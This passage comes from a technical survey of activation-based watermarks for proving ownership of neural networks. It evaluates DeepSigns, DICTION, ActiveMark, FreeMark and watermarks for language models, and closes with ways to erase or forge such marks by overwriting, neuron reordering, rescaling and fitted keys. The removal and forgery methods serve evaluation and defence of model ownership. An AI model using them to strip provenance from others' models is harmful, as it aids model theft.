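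Rouhani and colleagues also tested one network that doesn't process images, a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Its second layer carried a watermark of only four bits.

### Fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting

To test fine-tuning, Rouhani and colleagues dropped the two extra loss terms and continued training the marked networks on the original data for 50, 100 or 200 epochs (passes through the training data). The original training took about 300. In all three networks with hidden-layer marks, the average bit error rate over ten repetitions was zero for every run length. The output-layer mark also remained detectable, including after 10 and 20 epochs on ImageNet, where the original training took 90.

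This test is milder than the number of epochs suggests because it used the learning rate from the final stage of the original training, when the steps are usually small and the network has mostly converged. DeepSigns argues that a thief who used a higher rate to disturb the activations would ruin the model's accuracy. If so, the mark would be safe in practice, since a ruined copy is worth little, but the paper does not report accuracy and error rates at higher learning rates.

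The reported accuracy of the small convolutional network after 200 epochs of fine-tuning also changed between versions, from 59.86% in the 2018 preprint to 78.89% in the 2019 paper. The mark survived intact in both. The earlier result is more surprising because it suggests that the bits can survive even when the network gets worse at its main task, though the mark was only four bits long.

After pruning each network, Rouhani and colleagues briefly retrained the remaining weights to recover accuracy. They report that the mark survived pruning of up to 90% of the weights on MNIST and up to 99% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, they give a limit of 80% for WideResNet on CIFAR-10, compared with 65% for the earlier watermark in weights. In the 2018 preprint, the output-layer mark survived pruning of only up to 60% on MNIST and 35% on CIFAR-10. When pruning damaged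 the hidden-layer bits, the network had also lost a good deal of accuracy.

The overwriting test assumes a thief who knows the method and the marked layer but not the key, and who embeds a second mark with a new key. The original hidden-layer bits could again be read without error. A test on WideResNet compared DeepSigns with the older method of putting the watermark in the weights, varying the length of the thief's mark relative to the number of weights or activations available. When the mark's length equaled that number, about 31% of the older method's bits were wrong. When the mark was three times as long, 51% were wrong, which is no better than guessing. DeepSigns had no errors in either case.

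Overwriting did more damage to the output-layer mark. With 20 key images, the average number of mismatches rose from zero to between 8.3 and 9.2 on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, where the detection threshold was 13, and to 10.5 on ImageNet, where it was 19. Overwriting destroyed about half the key, and the mark survived only because the detection rule tolerates many errors.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a later comparison of methods that use secret inputs, also found the output-layer mark fragile, ranking DeepSigns as one of the two methods most vulnerable to fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, its key images lay closer to the boundaries between classes than those of the two most robust methods. Fine-tuning shifts the boundaries slightly, which is enough to change the answer for an image close to one. Choosing images in sparsely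 occupied regions evidently doesn't guarantee that they are far from a boundary.

The two marks also use different trigger images. The hidden-layer mark uses ordinary images for the network's task, while the output-layer mark uses random images unlike anything in the training data. Li and colleagues suggest that ordinary trigger images make a mark harder to remove, because the network must use the same learned features for the mark and for the task. The hidden-layer mark's better results under pruning and overwriting fit this suggestion, though the marks differ in many other ways.

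### How often an unrelated network would match

Rouhani and colleagues tested for false alarms by sending key images to six unmarked networks for each of their smaller benchmarks. Three had the same architecture as the marked network but different weights, and three had other architectures. They repeated this with ten sets of 20 key images and never got a false alarm. An earlier method, which uses images close to the class boundaries, gave false alarms on some of these networks every time.

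That makes 180 checks on three benchmarks without an error. If the true false-alarm rate were as high as 1%, and the checks were independent, there would still be about a one in six chance of seeing no false alarms. The result is compatible with the calculated rate of 0.04%, but the sample is far too small to confirm it.

More importantly, the test used only output labels. Rouhani and colleagues did not report reading the hidden-layer bits from any unrelated network. The 2018 preprint explains that an owner with white-box access can see at once whether a suspect network has a different architecture, and it treats the question for networks with the same architecture as equivalent to fine-tuning. But fine-tuned copies are derived models that should carry the mark, so finding it in them doesn't show whether it would turn up in a network that someone else trained from scratch.

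The experiment leaves out the probability that an unrelated network matches the hidden-layer mark by chance, but this can be calculated. If an unrelated network's bits behave like fair coin tosses, it has a 1 in 16 chance of perfectly matching a four-bit mark for each marked class. An owner who marked one class and checked six unrelated networks would have about a 32% chance of at least one perfect match. Marking two classes reduces the chance for one network to 1 in 256.

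Accepting a perfect match in any layer makes chance matches even more likely. If an owner put four bits into a single class in each of three layers, about 18% of unrelated networks would match in at least one layer. Two of the three networks in the white-box tests carried only four bits per class. The tests provide evidence that those marks survive fine-tuning, but the marks are too short to support an accusation. The third network, WideResNet, carried 128 bits per class, which makes a chance match practically impossible.

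Lukas and colleagues read hidden-layer bits from 30 unmarked networks for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet, using 100 random keys of 100 bits each. They then estimated the share of matching bits that an unmarked network would exceed only 5% of the time. It was 52.5% for CIFAR-10 and 58.5% for ImageNet. A hundred fair coin tosses would give about 58%, so the ImageNet figure is close to chance and the CIFAR-10 figure is lower. This is good evidence that a long enough hidden-layer mark rarely produces a false match on an unmarked network. But a 5% error rate is too high for a legal accusation, so an owner would need a much stricter threshold.

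### The objections of Bellafqira and Coatrieux

Bellafqira and Coatrieux rebuilt DeepSigns from the published description and raised several objections. They had a reason to look for weaknesses because they had designed a competing method, but they published their code.

They object that the clusters in the Gaussian mixture depend on the particular solution that training has reached. Fine-tuning may move the network to another solution of similar accuracy, where two images that used to share a cluster no longer do. On this view, the mixture is a poor foundation for a watermark that has to survive fine-tuning.

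The objection weakens the justification for DeepSigns more than it affects how the method works. To read the mark, the owner does not fit the clusters again, but averages the activations of the same trigger images, whatever cluster they now belong to. The mark is lost only if those averages have moved too far. Since the number of mixture components equals the number of classes, the training labels can also define the groups without a mixture.

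A related objection is that loss₂ moves the averages of the trigger images wherever the bits require, with no term to keep them near their original positions, so a long string can move them far. Yet the trigger images are only 1% of the training data and look like other images of their class. Once the owner stops enforcing the bits, ordinary training treats them like the rest, and Bellafqira and Coatrieux expect that a few epochs may be enough to pull their averages back. The resemblance that, according to Li and colleagues, should make the mark hard to separate from the task would then also help to erase it.

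Bellafqira and Coatrieux also found that the original paper does not make clear whether the owner trains on the trigger set alone. When they trained on it alone, accuracy on new images dropped. Training on the whole dataset preserved accuracy but reduced the number of bits the watermark could hold.

The objection about ReLU is that its outputs, and therefore their averages, are never negative. The averages that best fit the owner's string will usually include negative values, because the matrix contains both positive and negative numbers, so training could aim for averages that the layer can't produce. Bellafqira and Coatrieux avoided this problem by using the values before the nonlinearity, and say that they needed to do so to match the published performance.

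A ReLU layer can still carry the watermark, but it has room for fewer bits because its averages can't be negative. In the worked example, the starting averages (1.0, −0.5, 2.0) could not come from a ReLU layer, but the final ones (0.4, 0.1, 2.1) could, and they carry the right bits. Each bit restricts the averages to one side of a plane, and the restrictions become harder to satisfy together as bits are added. If the averages can take any value, a random string has an even chance of fitting when it has twice as many bits as the layer has features. If they can't be negative, the string can be only half as long for the same chance. A layer with 512 features has ample room for 128 bits either way.

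### The test with 256 bits

In their own experiments, Bellafqira and Coatrieux gave each network a 256-bit mark, with 128 bits in each of two classes. They chose this length because it suits an owner's identifier or the output of SHA-256, a standard function for turning data into a fixed-length code. They then fine-tuned the networks for 50, 100 and 150 epochs, and separately overwrote the mark with a new 256-bit one. The table gives the bit error rates.

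| Network | Images | After marking | After 50, 100 and 150 epochs | After overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 0 | 53%, 51%, 52% | 43% |
| Small convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 0 | 36%, 42%, 40% | 37% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 0 | 21%, 34%, 36% | 9% |
| LeNet | MNIST | 12.5% | 54%, 55%, 54% | 48% |

The mark disappeared from the fully connected network, where the original paper had found a perfect four-bit mark after 200 epochs. LeNet never held the whole mark. Its marked layer has only 64 features, so each class had to carry two bits per feature. At that length, a random string fits only half the time, even without the limit on negative values.

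After 150 epochs, the four networks had accuracies of 98.54%, 86.89%, 91.13% and 98.91%, all within 0.3 points of their accuracy before marking. This contradicts the argument that a thief can't disturb the activations without ruining the network, at least for a mark of this length.

The two sets of results are not directly comparable, however. Bellafqira and Coatrieux used a longer mark and also a harsher attack. They started fine-tuning at ten times the final learning rate, to let the network find a new solution, and lowered it after 20 epochs. They also set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 1 instead of 0.01, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, because the mark did not survive fine-tuning at 0.01 either in the journal version of the paper (Bellafqira and Coatrieux, 2025). No published test varies the length of the mark and the learning rate separately, so it is uncertain how much each contributed.

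In the original DeepSigns paper, Rouhani and colleagues found that a layer could hold up to 64 bits on MNIST and 128 on CIFAR-10. Beyond this, accuracy fell and bit errors rose, even without an attack. With more bits, the averages have to satisfy more restrictions at once, so some projections are likely to end up close to zero, like the 0.27 in the worked example, where a small drift is enough to flip their sign.

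But a damaged long mark can still be better evidence than a perfect short one. After 50 epochs, ResNet18 had 21% of its 256 bits wrong, so about 202 were right. An unrelated network would get 128 right on average and reach 202 by chance less than once in a billion billion attempts. Even after 150 epochs, with 36% wrong, the match is far better than chance would normally produce. An owner can detect both copies by setting a threshold for the bit error rate in advance, as Lukas and colleagues do, instead of requiring a rate of zero. No threshold would help for the fully connected network, because its bits were no closer to the owner's string than random ones.

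## Later watermarks in activations: DICTION, ActiveMark and FreeMark

To mark a hidden layer, DeepSigns uses real training images as triggers and averages their activations by class. A fixed random matrix turns those averages into bits, and the owner trains the model until the right bits come out. Later methods change parts of this design. DICTION replaces the training images with noise and the matrix with a small trained network. ActiveMark doesn't use classes and reads its message from the model's output. FreeMark leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the key instead. All three put more of the mark into the owner's key, which affects what a match can prove.

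### DICTION: noise images and a trained decoder

Bellafqira and Coatrieux proposed DICTION in a 2022 preprint to fix the problems they had found in DeepSigns, and published a revised version in a journal in 2025. To keep further training from erasing the watermark, DICTION replaces the training images with random noise, drawing each pixel from a standard normal distribution. A classifier's accuracy hardly depends on how it processes noise, so the owner can change that response with little harm to the model, and fine-tuning on ordinary images does little to reverse the change. Noise images also belong to no class, so the method needs neither a Gaussian mixture nor class averages.

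DICTION also replaces the fixed random matrix of DeepSigns with a projection network whose weights can be adjusted. The network has two fully connected layers, takes in the activations of the marked layer and gives one output per bit. For a layer with 512 features and a mark of 256 bits, it has about 197,000 adjustable weights, while DeepSigns would use 65,536 fixed random numbers.

The owner starts with a finished model, makes a copy to carry the mark, and freezes the original. Training then repeats these steps:

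1. Generate a batch of noise images and run them through both models up to the chosen layer.
2. Train the projection network to output the owner's string b for activations from the copy, and a random string r for activations from the original.
3. Train the copy on its ordinary task, with a penalty that grows with the distance between the projection network's output and b.

If P is the projection network, f′ the copy's activations, f the original's, and δ a measure of the distance between two strings, the two losses are

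copy: loss₀ + λ · δ(P(f′), b)

projection network: λ · [δ(P(f′), b) + δ(P(f), r)]

The last term is there to prevent false matches. Without it, the projection network could learn to output b for any input, and the owner would then find the mark in every model.

This procedure loosely resembles a generative adversarial network, to which Bellafqira and Coatrieux compare it. In such a network, a generator is trained to produce fake examples that fool a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. Here the copy and the projection network are both trained to reduce the same distance, δ(P(f′), b). The only opposing pressure comes from the requirement that the frozen original's activations lead to a different string.

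To read the mark, the owner runs fresh noise images through the suspect model, averages the projection network's outputs and rounds each average to 0 or 1. There is no fixed set of trigger images to store or leak, but the owner must keep the projection network secret.

### How DICTION compares with DeepSigns

For the journal version, Bellafqira and Coatrieux put 256-bit marks into the second-to-last layer of four small image classifiers. They attacked the marked networks by fine-tuning them as in the preprint and by writing a second mark over the first. The DICTION mark had a bit error rate of zero in every test, so the table gives error rates only for DeepSigns.

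| Network | Accuracy without a mark | With DICTION | With DeepSigns | DeepSigns errors after 100 epochs | DeepSigns errors after overwriting with 256 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 98.06% | 98.06% | 97.73% | 14% | 20% |
| Small convolutional (CIFAR-10) | 87.17% | 85.65% | 85.18% | 2% | 37% |
| ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | 91.70% | 91.58% | 91.36% | 16% | 39% |
| LeNet (MNIST) | 99.16% | 99.10% | 98.75% | 33% | 48% |

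The journal abstract reports an accuracy loss of at most 0.5%, but the small convolutional network lost 1.5 points. DICTION still preserved accuracy slightly better than DeepSigns on all four networks.

The gap between DICTION and DeepSigns in robustness to fine-tuning is narrower than in the preprint, where DeepSigns lost about half its bits on the fully connected network. Even in LeNet, where a third of the DeepSigns bits were wrong, about 171 of 256 still matched, which would happen by chance in an unrelated network less than once in a million attempts. An owner with a sensible threshold could therefore have recognised all four fine-tuned copies with DeepSigns too. The methods differ more under overwriting, which left the DeepSigns mark in LeNet no better than random but damaged no DICTION bits, even when the attacker wrote 512 new bits. DICTION also survived pruning of 90% to 95% of the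 weights.

Bellafqira and Coatrieux say the projection network gives a much larger capacity, although they tested only 256-bit marks. The best support comes from LeNet, whose marked layer has only 64 features. In the preprint, DICTION stored the whole string there, while DeepSigns never did. DICTION succeeded partly because the projection network can itself store the string. Each of its outputs has its own bias, which can push that output toward 0 or 1 regardless of the activations.

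DICTION's mark is also harder to notice than that of DeepSigns. In the fully connected network, the marked layer's activations had a mean of 1.42 and a standard deviation of 0.81 before marking. DICTION left these at 1.42 and 0.82, while DeepSigns moved them to −0.01 and 0.38. Bellafqira and Coatrieux also trained a detector on 700 marked and 700 unmarked LeNet models to see whether a thief could tell them apart. On new models it was right about half the time, the same as guessing. Marking took between 12% and 73% as long as the original training, and the share was largest for the smallest networks. Nobody has yet reported how long it takes for a large model.

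### What a DICTION match proves

A 256-bit match under DeepSigns is strong evidence because the owner fixes a random matrix in advance. The same reasoning does not apply to DICTION, which trains its projection network to produce b. The network can satisfy its loss by distinguishing the marked copy's activations from the original's and outputting one string for each, so all 256 bits may depend on a single yes-or-no distinction.

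A third network, trained separately, would produce activations unlike those of either network that the projection network learned from. The projection network could classify them either way, and if it classified them as marked, most or all of the bits might match. Bellafqira and Coatrieux argue that the random string r prevents this, but they do not report testing it by reading the mark from any independently trained network, although they had trained 800 unmarked LeNet models for the detection test. DICTION therefore has better evidence of stability than DeepSigns but weaker evidence of specificity.

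The same flexibility may explain some of the robustness. A decoder that has learned to separate two models can still tell them apart after one has changed a lot, as long as the changes don't make it more like the other.

### ActiveMark: a message that passes through the model

DeepSigns and DICTION come from work on image classifiers. Many image models today are visual foundation models, which turn a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. These models have no fixed classes to average over, and other developers usually fine-tune them for their own tasks. Chistyakova and Pautov designed ActiveMark for such models and tested it on CLIP and DINOv2.

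The owner picks 1,000 images from ImageNet and gives each a random 32-bit message. Marking an image involves three parts:

- The first blocks of the model, which stay frozen, process the image and produce a hidden representation with many channels.
- A small network called the encoder takes the first channel together with the message, and its output replaces that channel.
- The remaining blocks process the altered representation, and a second small network, the decoder, reads 32 bits from the embedding that comes out.

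The owner trains the encoder, the decoder and the remaining blocks together to minimize

loss = ‖q − q′‖ + λ · ‖m − m′‖

Here q is the embedding from the original model, q′ is the embedding from the marked model, m is the inserted message, and m′ is the message the decoder reads. The first term keeps the model useful, and the second keeps the message readable.

When the owner checks a suspect model, the encoder inserts the message again. The test measures whether the suspect's later blocks still carry a message from the altered channel to the embedding in a form the decoder can read. The decoder works from the output, but the test requires white-box access because the owner has to replace a channel in the middle of the model.

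### Choosing the block

Chistyakova and Pautov chose the block for the encoder by finding where massive activations first appear. They ran 100 images through each model and averaged the five largest activations per image in every block. They expected the first block with a sharp rise to be a good place for a message, because these activations strongly influence everything after them. In CLIP the rise begins at block 12.

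They then tested the choice on CLIP by placing the message at different blocks. In the table, the detection rate before fine-tuning is the share of images whose message came back with no errors. After fine-tuning for segmentation (labelling every pixel), it is the share whose message came back with at most four errors.

| Block | Detection rate, no errors allowed | Average wrong bits out of 32 | Detection rate after fine-tuning, four errors allowed |
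|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15.96 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 14.38 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 11.26 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.938 | 0.14 | 0.983 |
| 13 | 0.960 | 0.61 | 0.980 |
| 14 | 0.483 | 1.77 | 0.610 |
| 15 | 0.940 | 0.89 | 0.810 |
| 21 | 0.939 | 0.33 | 0.945 |
| 22 | 0.931 | 0.15 | 0.864 |
| 23 | 0.569 | 0.85 | 0.882 |
| 24 | 0 | 15.91 | 0 |

The results improve sharply from block 11 to block 12, which has both the fewest wrong bits and the highest rate after fine-tuning. But the results for later blocks are uneven. Massive activations persist once they appear, so they can't explain why block 14 does much worse than blocks 13 and 15. Block 24 probably fails because it leaves few or no later blocks to train.

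The table covers one model, and Chistyakova and Pautov did not test what happens when the massive activations are removed. The evidence supports using these activations as a guide to where a message might work, but it is not enough to show that they are why it works.

### The threshold test

One image gives 32 bits, and the owner needs a rule for how many may be wrong. Let n be the number of bits and r the probability that a bit read from an unrelated model agrees with the message by chance. The probability that such a model has at most τ wrong bits is

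P = Σ (n choose j) · (1 − r)ʲ · rⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to τ

The owner picks the largest τ that keeps P below a chosen limit. With 32 bits and r = 0.5, a false match occurs about once in 100,000 images if four errors are allowed, and about once in 18,000 if five are allowed.

The owner then counts how many of the 1,000 images pass. Chistyakova and Pautov, allowing five errors per image, calculate that a copy has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing on fewer than 750 images, and that an unrelated model has less than a one-in-10,000 chance of passing on more than 600.

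The calculation behind these two figures is questionable because it uses the probability that a single bit agrees instead of the probability that a whole image passes. If each bit agreed 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about 36% of images would pass, with five or fewer errors. The substitution is harmless for unrelated models, because an image passes far less often than a bit agrees and the real risk of a false alarm should therefore be lower than calculated, but for copies it overstates the method's reliability.

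### ActiveMark after fine-tuning and pruning

Chistyakova and Pautov fine-tuned every layer of a watermarked DINOv2 for 10 epochs on several tasks, and separately pruned it. They compared ActiveMark with ADV-TRA and IPGuard, two existing methods for recognising copied classifiers.

| Change to the marked DINOv2 | ActiveMark | ADV-TRA | IPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, constant learning rate | 1.000 | 0.703 | 0.200 |
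| Classification, linear decay | 0.842 | 0.021 | 0 |
| Classification, cosine schedule | 0.998 | 0.123 | 0 |
| Segmentation | 0.990 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% of weights pruned | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.530 |
| 40% of weights pruned | 0.495 | 0.086 | 0 |

The message survived ordinary fine-tuning well, even when the new task was segmentation. The lower figure for linear decay may have little to do with the learning rate, because that run used photographs of pets while the other two classification runs used product images. The comparison with the other methods is somewhat uneven, because they were built for classifiers and Chistyakova and Pautov had to add a classification layer to DINOv2 to use them.

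Pruning 40% of the weights cut the detection rate to about half. If the same error tolerance applied, the pruned copy would fall below both the 750-image and the 600-image thresholds, and an investigator would wrongly conclude that it was not a copy. The DICTION mark tolerated much heavier pruning, but it was tested in small classifiers, which often have more weights than they need.

The evidence on false alarms is limited. ActiveMark detected no watermark in CLIP or in a version of DINOv2 with extra tokens called registers, but both are fairly easy tests because they differ from the marked model in architecture or training. The unmarked DINOv2 would be a harder test, because the marked blocks started from its weights and training kept the two models' embeddings close together. The comparison with ADV-TRA and IPGuard gives no figure for it.

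### FreeMark: fitting the key to the model

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) object in *FreeMark* that every earlier method changes the model and so puts its accuracy at risk. In their method, the owner leaves the model unchanged and fits the key to it, which reverses the DeepSigns procedure of training the model to fit a fixed key.

The owner chooses a string b of N bits, a layer with M features, and a trigger set with at least one training image from each class. Let f be the layer's average activations over the whole trigger set. The owner then makes the key in three steps:

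1. Draw a list μ of M random numbers from a standard normal distribution.
2. Use gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, to find a matrix A such that A · μ gives the string b. As in DeepSigns, a positive number stands for 1 and a negative one for 0.
3. Calculate d = αf − μ, where α is a scaling factor.

The secret key is the pair A and d. To check a suspect model with average activations g, an investigator computes A · (αg − d). For the owner's own model, g equals f, so αg − d is exactly μ, and the bits come out as b. For another model the result is

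A · μ + α · A · (g − f)

The second part measures how far the suspect's averages are from the owner's. If they are close, the signs stay the same and the string is preserved. If they are far apart, the bits become nearly random.

Suppose the layer has two features with averages f = (1, 3), μ = (0.5, −0.3), and the row of A for one bit is (2, −1). Then A · μ = 1.3, so the bit is 1. With α = 1, d = (0.5, 3.3). A fine-tuned copy with averages (1.1, 2.9) differs from d by (0.6, −0.4), which gives 2 × 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.6, so its bit is still 1. An unrelated model with averages (0.5, 4) gives 2 × 0 − 0.7 = −0.7, so its bit is 0.

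FreeMark works like a fingerprint, although Chen and colleagues call it a watermark. The key is an encoded record of the model's average activations at one layer, and the model itself contains no message.

### FreeMark's results

Chen and colleagues tested 512-bit strings on five image classifiers, and the right key gave no errors on any of them. For each classifier, they also trained two comparison networks with the same architecture and task, one with different training settings and the other with different training data. Error rates on these ten networks ranged from 47% to 52%, which is in the range expected by chance for 512 bits.

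This is useful evidence for specificity, which the DeepSigns experiments did not test for the hidden-layer mark. Average activations at one layer differed between networks with the same architecture and task. Ten networks is a small sample, though, and some of the difference may come from the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary in separately trained networks.

The evidence for stability is weaker. The error rate stayed at zero after fine-tuning, but Chen and colleagues kept part of each model's weights fixed and do not say which part. If they fixed every layer up to the one whose activations they read, those activations could not have changed. The error rate also stayed at zero after they removed all weights below 0.1 in absolute value, even in a convolutional network whose accuracy dropped from 76.8% to 66.4%.

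Overwriting can't damage a mark that isn't in the model, and Chen and colleagues present this as complete immunity. They add that an owner can attach any number of marks to one model, but anyone else who has the model can do the same.

### Keys fitted afterwards

A thief who downloads a model could choose a new string, pick some images, and follow the same three steps. The resulting key would extract the thief's string from the model without error, and probably from the owner's original as well. In a dispute, both parties would have a perfect match. A match shows that whoever made the key had access to this model or a closely related one, but not who trained it.

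To guard against forged keys, Chen and colleagues have owners deposit their keys with a trusted third party, which keeps them secret and does the checking. They also tested 200 forged keys on each model, and all gave error rates between 40% and 60%. But they filled these keys with random numbers, and random keys fail because they were not fitted to the model. They did not test fitted keys, which a thief would use.

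The third party could settle the dispute by recording when each key arrived. If the owner deposited a key before releasing the model, its earlier date would count strongly against a thief's later key. Chen and colleagues describe the third party as a safe place to store keys and extract marks, but do not mention dates. With dates, most of the evidence would come from the deposit, and the activations would link a fine-tuned copy to the deposited record.

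The scaling factor α is a further weakness. When α is very small, the term α · A · (g − f) almost vanishes, and the result is close to A · μ for every model. In the example above, setting α to 0.1 changes d to (−0.4, 0.6), and the unrelated model gives 2 × 0.45 − (−0.2) = 1.1, a false match. Chen and colleagues restrict α by requiring A · d to produce at least a minimum share of wrong bits, but a tiny α passes that check easily because d is then close to −μ, which flips nearly every bit.

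A dishonest claimant could therefore deposit a key that extracts the same string from any network with a layer of the right size. The ten comparison networks show that the honestly made keys in the experiments did not do this. A third party could catch a bad key by trying it on several unrelated networks before accepting it, but this test would not expose a key that a thief had fitted properly to a stolen model.

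### Activation watermarks for language models

Bellafqira and Coatrieux list language models as future work for DICTION. Other groups have since developed marks for them that use hidden states.

*SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) ties each bit to a fact the model already knows, such as that Paris is the capital of France. For each fact, it draws two random directions at right angles to each other, one for 0 and one for 1. It then uses model editing, which changes what a model stores about a subject through a small, directly calculated update to its weights. The update turns the hidden state for "Paris" toward the direction for the chosen bit, while a penalty keeps the answer "France" likely. To read a bit, the owner checks which direction the hidden state is closer to. Since each bit needs only one hidden state and its direction, the method makes no assumption about how activations are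 distributed.

The reasoning is that a thief who wants a useful model has to keep its facts, and so will keep the mark. That is plausible but not guaranteed, since a model could still give the right answer with a different hidden state.

Dai and colleagues tested six models of 7 to 14 billion weights. With white-box access, average error rates stayed below 1% after fine-tuning, quantization, merging and distillation (training one model to imitate another). If a service reveals the scores its model gives to selected next words, they can also read the mark from those scores. Fine-tuning shifts the scores, so they first estimate the shift with other prompts. In a test on five models, this correction reduced the error rate from 5–16% to at most one bit in 64.

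However, several of the attacks were mild. By default, the fine-tuning changed only layers 5 to 10. The merging test combined a marked model with a fine-tuned version of itself, giving the marked model 70% of the weight. In the distillation test, the attacker started with the marked model and trained it to imitate another one. Training a fresh model to imitate the marked one would be a much harder test.

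The loss in quality is also larger than the "negligible" one Dai and colleagues describe. Scores on 15 language tests changed by 0.022 on average with a 64-bit mark and 0.058 with 512 bits. If the scores run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, these are changes of about two and six percentage points.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models*, keep more of the DeepSigns design. They average projections of hidden states over a set of secret prompts and read each bit from the sign. Their innovation is in choosing the directions that carry the mark. They look for directions that matter to the model's predictions but change little under simulated compression, by solving

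F u = λ C u

Here u is a direction, F measures how strongly predictions respond to changes along it, and C measures how much compression disturbs it. A high λ means that a direction is important and stable. The method excludes the directions with the highest λ, because writing a mark there badly damages the model, and those with the lowest, because a thief could easily remove a mark from them.

Before any attack, Ding and colleagues recovered every bit from the five marked models. After light fine-tuning, they recovered between 87.5% and 100% of the bits. After distillation, the share was 100% for one model, 87.5% for another, 75% for two and 62.5% for Llama-3-8B. These figures are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that the mark has only eight bits. An unrelated model would match at least five of eight bits about 36% of the time, so the Llama-3-8B result is hardly evidence of ownership.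 Ding and colleagues also use a continuous score that may retain more information than the rounded bits, and they say that their guarantees do not cover unrestricted distillation. The mark noticeably reduced some models' performance. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, DeepSeek-7B-Chat fell from 67.4% to 60.4%.

*PathMark* (2026) watermarks mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. A secret trigger makes the router send every token through a chosen set of experts in certain layers. The owner needs white-box access to check which experts were active, but does not use the activation values.

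Activations have also been a disappointing basis for marking generated text, a separate problem from proving who owns a model. In *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, Pletenev (2026) pushed a model's activations in a chosen direction, such as greater formality, while it wrote, then fed the text back into the model to look for the trace. After another program paraphrased the sentences, detection using the best direction had an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.81 for a standard text watermark. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a marked text above an unmarked one, so 0.5 is guessing.

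### The MPAI specification

Standards bodies have begun to describe how to test marks in neural networks. MPAI, an organisation whose full name is Moving Picture, Audio and Data Coding by Artificial Intelligence, published a technical specification for neural network watermarking technologies in 2026. It evaluates three methods, and none of them reads hidden activations:

- No-Constraint Traceability takes the values of secretly selected weights as a fingerprint, or changes them to make a watermark.
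- Regularization Term Watermarking is the method of Uchida and colleagues, which uses a secret matrix to write bits into a layer's weights during training.
- Trigger-Based Watermarking trains the model to give set labels to unrelated images, and the owner checks the labels.

The second of these uses the same kind of projection and loss as DeepSigns, but applies them to averaged weights. In MPAI's tests on two image classifiers, all its watermark bits could still be read correctly after fine-tuning, added noise, quantization and pruning, even when these changes had ruined the model.

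The specification could be extended to include activation-based methods. Anyone can ask MPAI to add a technology, and if its watermarking committee accepts the request, the proposer supplies a detailed description, documented software and the training settings. DICTION has public code and could in principle be submitted this way.

An owner would learn little about false accusations from the MPAI tests, though, because a method could do well in every required test and still match models that the owner never made. The tests measure the mark's effect on the model's performance, its robustness to changes, and the computation it requires. MPAI lists "unicity", meaning that different networks should have different fingerprints, as a property of a good fingerprint, but its evaluation of fingerprints covers only robustness and computation.

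## How activation watermarks are erased or falsely claimed

Some changes to a network alter a hidden layer's activations but leave every output the same, so a thief may be able to erase an activation watermark without damaging the model. Rouhani and colleagues argued that nobody could erase the DeepSigns mark without ruining the network, because fine-tuning and pruning change what a model computes and so risk damaging it along with the mark. The 2021 survey by Li and colleagues calls a mark robust if it survives ordinary processing, and secure if it also survives someone trying to remove it, so an activation watermark can be robust without being secure.

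### Why identical models can have different activations

The neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order. A model file has to list them in some order, but the next layer only multiplies each neuron's value by a weight and adds the results, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

In the DeepSigns example, the marked layer ended with average activations of (0.4, 0.1, 2.1). Suppose that a neuron in the next layer gives these three values the weights 1, 2 and 0.5. It computes

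0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 2.1 × 0.5 = 1.65

If someone swaps the first and third neurons, the averages become (2.1, 0.1, 0.4). Swapping the corresponding weights gives

2.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.65

The same cancellation happens for every single input, so all later layers receive the same numbers and the model behaves identically. The owner's projection matrix, however, still expects the old order. The two projections are now

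2.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.47

2.1 × (−1.0) + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3 = −1.94

The owner's string was 1 1, and the reading is now 1 0.

Rescaling has a similar effect in layers that use ReLU, because doubling the input to ReLU doubles its output. If the first neuron's weights and bias double, its average rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and halving the weight that the next layer gives it keeps the network's output the same. The second projection falls from 0.27 to −0.13, which again flips the second bit. The sigmoid does not scale in this way, so a sigmoid layer allows reordering but not rescaling.

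The third possibility is to pad the layer with idle neurons, whose contributions to the next layer are zero or cancel out. The layer then outputs more numbers than the projection matrix has rows, so the owner can't multiply them by the matrix until someone decides which to leave out. Suppose the padded averages are (0.4, 0.7, 0.1, 2.1), where 0.7 belongs to an idle neuron. An investigator who kept the first three would compute projections of 0.98 and −0.09, and would also read the bits 1 0.

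These changes are a problem for using activations as a fingerprint. The neurons in a layer of 512 can be arranged in more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ orders without changing the function the network computes. Any method that relies on which neuron produced which value therefore depends on the order in which the file stores the neurons, as well as on that function.

### Tests of reordering, rescaling and padding

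Lukas and colleagues reordered neurons in image classifiers carrying eleven kinds of watermark. Only DeepSigns failed, and it did so on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The static watermark of Uchida and colleagues survived, but it failed in a later test that also used rescaling. Uchida's method averages weights before reading the watermark, and the order of the terms doesn't change an average, so the result may depend on which neurons change places.

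In *Linear Functionality Equivalence Attack against Deep Neural Network Watermarks*, Li, Wang and Liew (2023) proved that for ReLU layers, reordering and multiplying by positive numbers are the only linear changes that the next layer can always undo. They applied both changes to six networks, ranging from a small digit classifier to the language model RoBERTa-Large, and tried five ownership tests, four of which use activations. For each network, they trained 20 marked copies and 20 independent ones and measured how well each test separated the two groups.

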